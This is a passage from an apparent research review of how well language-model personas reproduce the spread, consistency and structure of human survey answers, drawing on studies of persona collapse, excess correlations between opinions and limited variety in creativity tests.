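| Method | Single questions | Combinations of answers | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
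|---|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.507 |
| Trained on single answers | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.363 |
| Trained on questions in a fixed order | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.084 |
| Combined method | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.078 |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.007 |

Training on single answers made the answers to each question much more accurate but left a large error in alpha, which depends on how answers to different questions combine. The combined method kept that accuracy and removed most of the error in alpha. With only 1,000 training respondents, it still roughly halved the error on combinations of answers compared with single-answer training.

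The combinations in this test came from questions meant to measure the same value or the same kind of confidence, and relationships between such questions are probably among the easiest to learn. The inventory results showed that a model can sometimes reproduce a questionnaire's factor structure. A simulated public also has to keep unrelated opinions unrelated, which this test hardly examines.

### Differences between personas and randomness within one

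Even a realistic spread of answers can come from the wrong source. The law of total variance divides the variance of an answer X into two parts:

Var(X) = Var(E[X | persona]) + E[Var(X | persona)]

The first term is the variance of the personas' average answers. The second is the variance in one persona's repeated answers, averaged over personas. Each simulated population below splits 50/50 on a yes/no question, so its total variance is 0.25.

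| Simulated population | Between personas | Within a persona | Share between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every persona says "yes" half of the time | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half say "yes" 90 percent of the time, half 10 percent | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Half always say "yes", half always "no" | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The share of variance in answers that lies between personas is also the correlation expected if every persona answered the question twice. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) use this share to measure reliability and compare it with the answers of real people surveyed twice.

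Three models were given the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the models' answers as in people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the models' answers as in people's. Even after the totals for each question were corrected, the correlations between unrelated issues on one survey were still 1.5 times the human level for Qwen and 2.4 times for Gemma. GPT-6.1-Sol's results were the most extreme, but it answered the whole questionnaire at once, which may have encouraged it to be consistent.

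Making the answers more random weakens the excess correlations, but it also makes each persona contradict itself. Higher randomness settings, invented backstories and instructions to hold mixed views lowered the reliability of Qwen's personas to between 33 and 59 percent of the human level. When the researchers forced these personas to answer consistently, the excess correlations returned.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting, randomly drawn traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and issues on which it disagrees with its party. Personas less interested in politics disagreed with their party more often. On the survey used to design the method, this kept reliability at 95 percent of the human level with a correlation error of 1.68. The other personas had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 when made to answer consistently, and two samples of real people differed by 1.10.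 Because the traits are random, they can make the population more realistic without making any persona resemble a particular person.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured what is lost when personas include only recorded traits. They built 14,000 personas from European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared the simulated answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The traits in the personas explained 19 percent of the variance in the respondents' answers. In the same units, they explained 62 percent for answers simulated with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 percent for those simulated with GPT-5-mini.

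Most of the variance in the human data therefore comes from differences between people who share a profile, along with some inconsistency in each person's answers. Rerunning a persona produced only 12 percent as much variation as remained among people after accounting for their profiles. The study's figures also imply that Gemini's total variance was nearly 90 percent of the human total, so someone who checked only the overall spread would have found little wrong.

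The simulated answers also followed fewer distinct patterns than people's answers did. On a scale from 1, if the answers to all 15 questions move together, to 15, if they are all unrelated, people scored 9.7 and the two models scored 5.0 and 5.3.

### Persona collapse

When a model receives many different personas but the differences disappear from its answers, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call it persona collapse. They gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and had them fill in a Big Five inventory with 44 statements. They compared the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans from Twin-2K-500, treating each completed inventory as a point in a space with 44 dimensions. They used three measures:

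- Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one persona nearby. "Nearby" depends on how close that person's nearest human neighbors are.
- Uniformity shows whether the points are scattered or clustered. It is about 0.5 for a natural scatter and approaches 1 for tight clusters.
- Complexity estimates how many independent ways neighboring points differ from one another.

| Respondents | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
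|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, chose the middle option 84 percent of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, looks the most varied, but few of its answers were close to any real person's. When it wrote three self-introductions for each persona, only 17 percent of the variation in their language was between personas, and the rest was between introductions for the same persona.

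Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely raised coverage or complexity. Using a million personas to broaden a narrow simulation would probably just add points close to the existing ones. But collapse in one task doesn't establish collapse in another, since CoSER-Llama-8B gave the most complex answers of all eight models to a set of moral dilemmas.

The comparison with people is imperfect. The personas combined varied attributes from many countries, while the people were all American. Each persona also had a low, neutral or high level of each trait, which could itself produce clusters.

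The models that followed these levels most closely put "high" and "low" personas more than 6 standard deviations apart, and Qwen3-32B put them 13.7 apart. Xiao and colleagues point out that psychologists consider a difference of 2 between groups huge. A fairer comparison would be the gap between people in the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve, which is about 4 on the same measure, but these models exceeded that too. The study included none of the leading general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

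### Whether the remaining differences are in the right places

A simulation with too little variety could still be useful if it kept the largest human disagreements. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, using OpinionQA, the moral dilemmas of the Moral Machine experiment, and ratings of how appealing websites look. They defined groups by up to four attributes, found pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, and had models answer as each group. They then correlated the size of the human disagreement with the distance between the models' answers for the same pairs.

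| Task | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | −0.26 | 0.30 |
| Moral dilemmas | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| Website appeal | −0.37 | 0.10 |

A model that preserved the pattern of human disagreement should have a strong positive correlation. GPT-4o had the lowest correlation for websites, and it was negative, so pairs that differed more among people tended to differ less in its answers.

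The test makes high correlations hard to achieve. Choosing only pairs that disagree strongly leaves a narrow range of disagreement to predict, which weakens any correlation. Groups defined by four attributes can also be very small, so some of the largest gaps between them will be sampling noise that no model could reproduce. Both problems would pull the correlations toward zero, so they explain the weak results better than the clearly negative ones.

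The researchers also measured the distance between a model's internal representations of different personas. In a post-trained Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.4 for personas with only an age and gender to 5.9 when they also had an education, a decision-making style and a background. In the base version, it fell from 9.1 to 6.0. Post-training therefore seems to have exaggerated the differences between simple personas while barely changing the differences between detailed ones.

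This result is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that interviews and survey records made digital twins more accurate. Those records contained a real person's own statements, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues added general descriptions of invented people. Extra detail can help a model predict someone's answers only if it carries information about those answers.

### Populations made of models

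In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) studied many networks because, they argue, a result from one model could be a fluke, just as a psychologist would not draw conclusions about people from one volunteer. Their reason was not to get the variety that one model lacks. They decided against pooling different models because some behaviors appear only in particular ones.

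Their tool, PopulationLM, makes altered copies of a network by switching off a random subset of its artificial neurons, normally 10 percent. The researchers made 50 copies of each of nine early language models. Each copy kept the same neurons switched off throughout, so the researchers could compare its responses under different conditions, much as they would a person's.

One experiment tested whether models link typical members of a category, such as a robin for birds, more strongly to the category's name. The effect appeared across the copies but was weaker than in the original models. Another experiment tested structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered. In the five models that seemed to show it, the structure hardly mattered, because a preceding sentence with the same meaning but a different structure had 93 to 98 percent as much effect.

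The copies can show whether an effect persists after small changes to a network, which is useful to know before attributing a human trait to the network. Roberts and colleagues do not claim that the copies approximate a group of people.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models from different developers with 102 people on three creativity tests: thinking of unusual uses for an object, writing a chain of associated words, and listing ten unrelated words. They collected answers from 22 models but used seven, one from each model family, for the main comparison. The table shows the average distance in meaning between two respondents' answers, where a higher figure means more variety.

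| Test | Between people | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Word chains | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

Individual models were about as original as people, but the models' answers were much more alike than people's were. When asked for unusual uses of objects, models from different families gave answers that were hardly more varied than those from five Llama models (0.445 against 0.441, using a longer list of objects). Asking the models to be as bold and original as possible raised the variety from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

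Part of the gap came from the form of the answers. When the researchers counted only one-word uses, the gap was narrower, with figures of 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models. The statistical tests also make the comparison look more certain than it is, because seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a creativity test doesn't measure opinions. But sixteen newer models made overlapping errors on survey questions, which also suggests that a panel of models contains fewer independent views than its size implies.

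PopulationLM samples from a precisely defined population, all the copies of one network that this kind of random damage could produce. Its results can generalize to those copies, but not to people or other models. The 22 models, by contrast, were ones with public interfaces, not a random sample from a list of models, so a margin of error calculated from them has no clear meaning.

A researcher could usefully define a population of models as, for example, all the chatbot replies that users receive in a month, with each model weighted by its share of use. A study of that population could show how varied the replies are, but not what the users themselves think.

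### From a group's percentages to a person

When a model's answers closely match a group's, they support a claim about that group on those questions, but a claim about how groups differ needs a separate test. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could tell which of two groups would be more likely to give an answer. The models picked the right group 57 to 70 percent of the time, while two halves of the human respondents agreed on the group 95 percent of the time. Adjusting the models' confidence to fit the human data improved their overall match with people's answers but could not correct the order of the groups.

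A strong overall correlation can also hide errors in finer comparisons. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2024), GPT-4's average ratings of sentence plausibility had a correlation of up to 0.92 with people's. The model was good at filtering out implausible sentences but could not reliably tell whether two sentences were equally plausible.

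To claim that simulated respondents resemble a population, a researcher has to name the population and draw or weight the personas to match it. A varied collection of personas does not by itself have a target population. Each simulated respondent's answers should also combine in realistic ways, including weak correlations where people's opinions are unrelated. The personas should be about as consistent as real people who take the survey twice. For each test, the fair benchmark is another sample of real people.

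None of this would show that a simulated respondent matches a particular person. Suppose 60 percent of a group answers "yes", and a model reproduces that split exactly by assigning answers to its members at random. On average, the assigned answer will be right for 52 percent of members (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60 percent if the model assigned "yes" to everyone.

Testing a claim about individuals therefore requires each person's own answers to questions the model has not seen, and the model should predict those answers better than the person's labels alone would allow. In the European data, a perfect estimate of the average answer for each profile would have correlated with individuals' answers at about 0.44, the square root of 0.192. Suchecki and Florès found correlations of only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

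The same models' answers correlated with the estimated profile averages at 0.59 and 0.55. If the models' answers held no information about a person beyond the profile, their expected correlations with individuals' answers would be about 0.59 × 0.44 and 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.26 and 0.24, which is close to the observed values. The simulated answers are better understood as rough estimates of what is typical for a profile than as the answers of the specific people whose details were used.

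A dataset's form limits which of these claims it can test. GlobalOpinionQA and SubPOP record the share of each group that chose each option, which is enough to test whether a model's answers match a group's, but they don't record which answers came from the same person. Testing combinations of answers requires a file with one row per respondent, and testing consistency requires some of those respondents to answer the same questions again.
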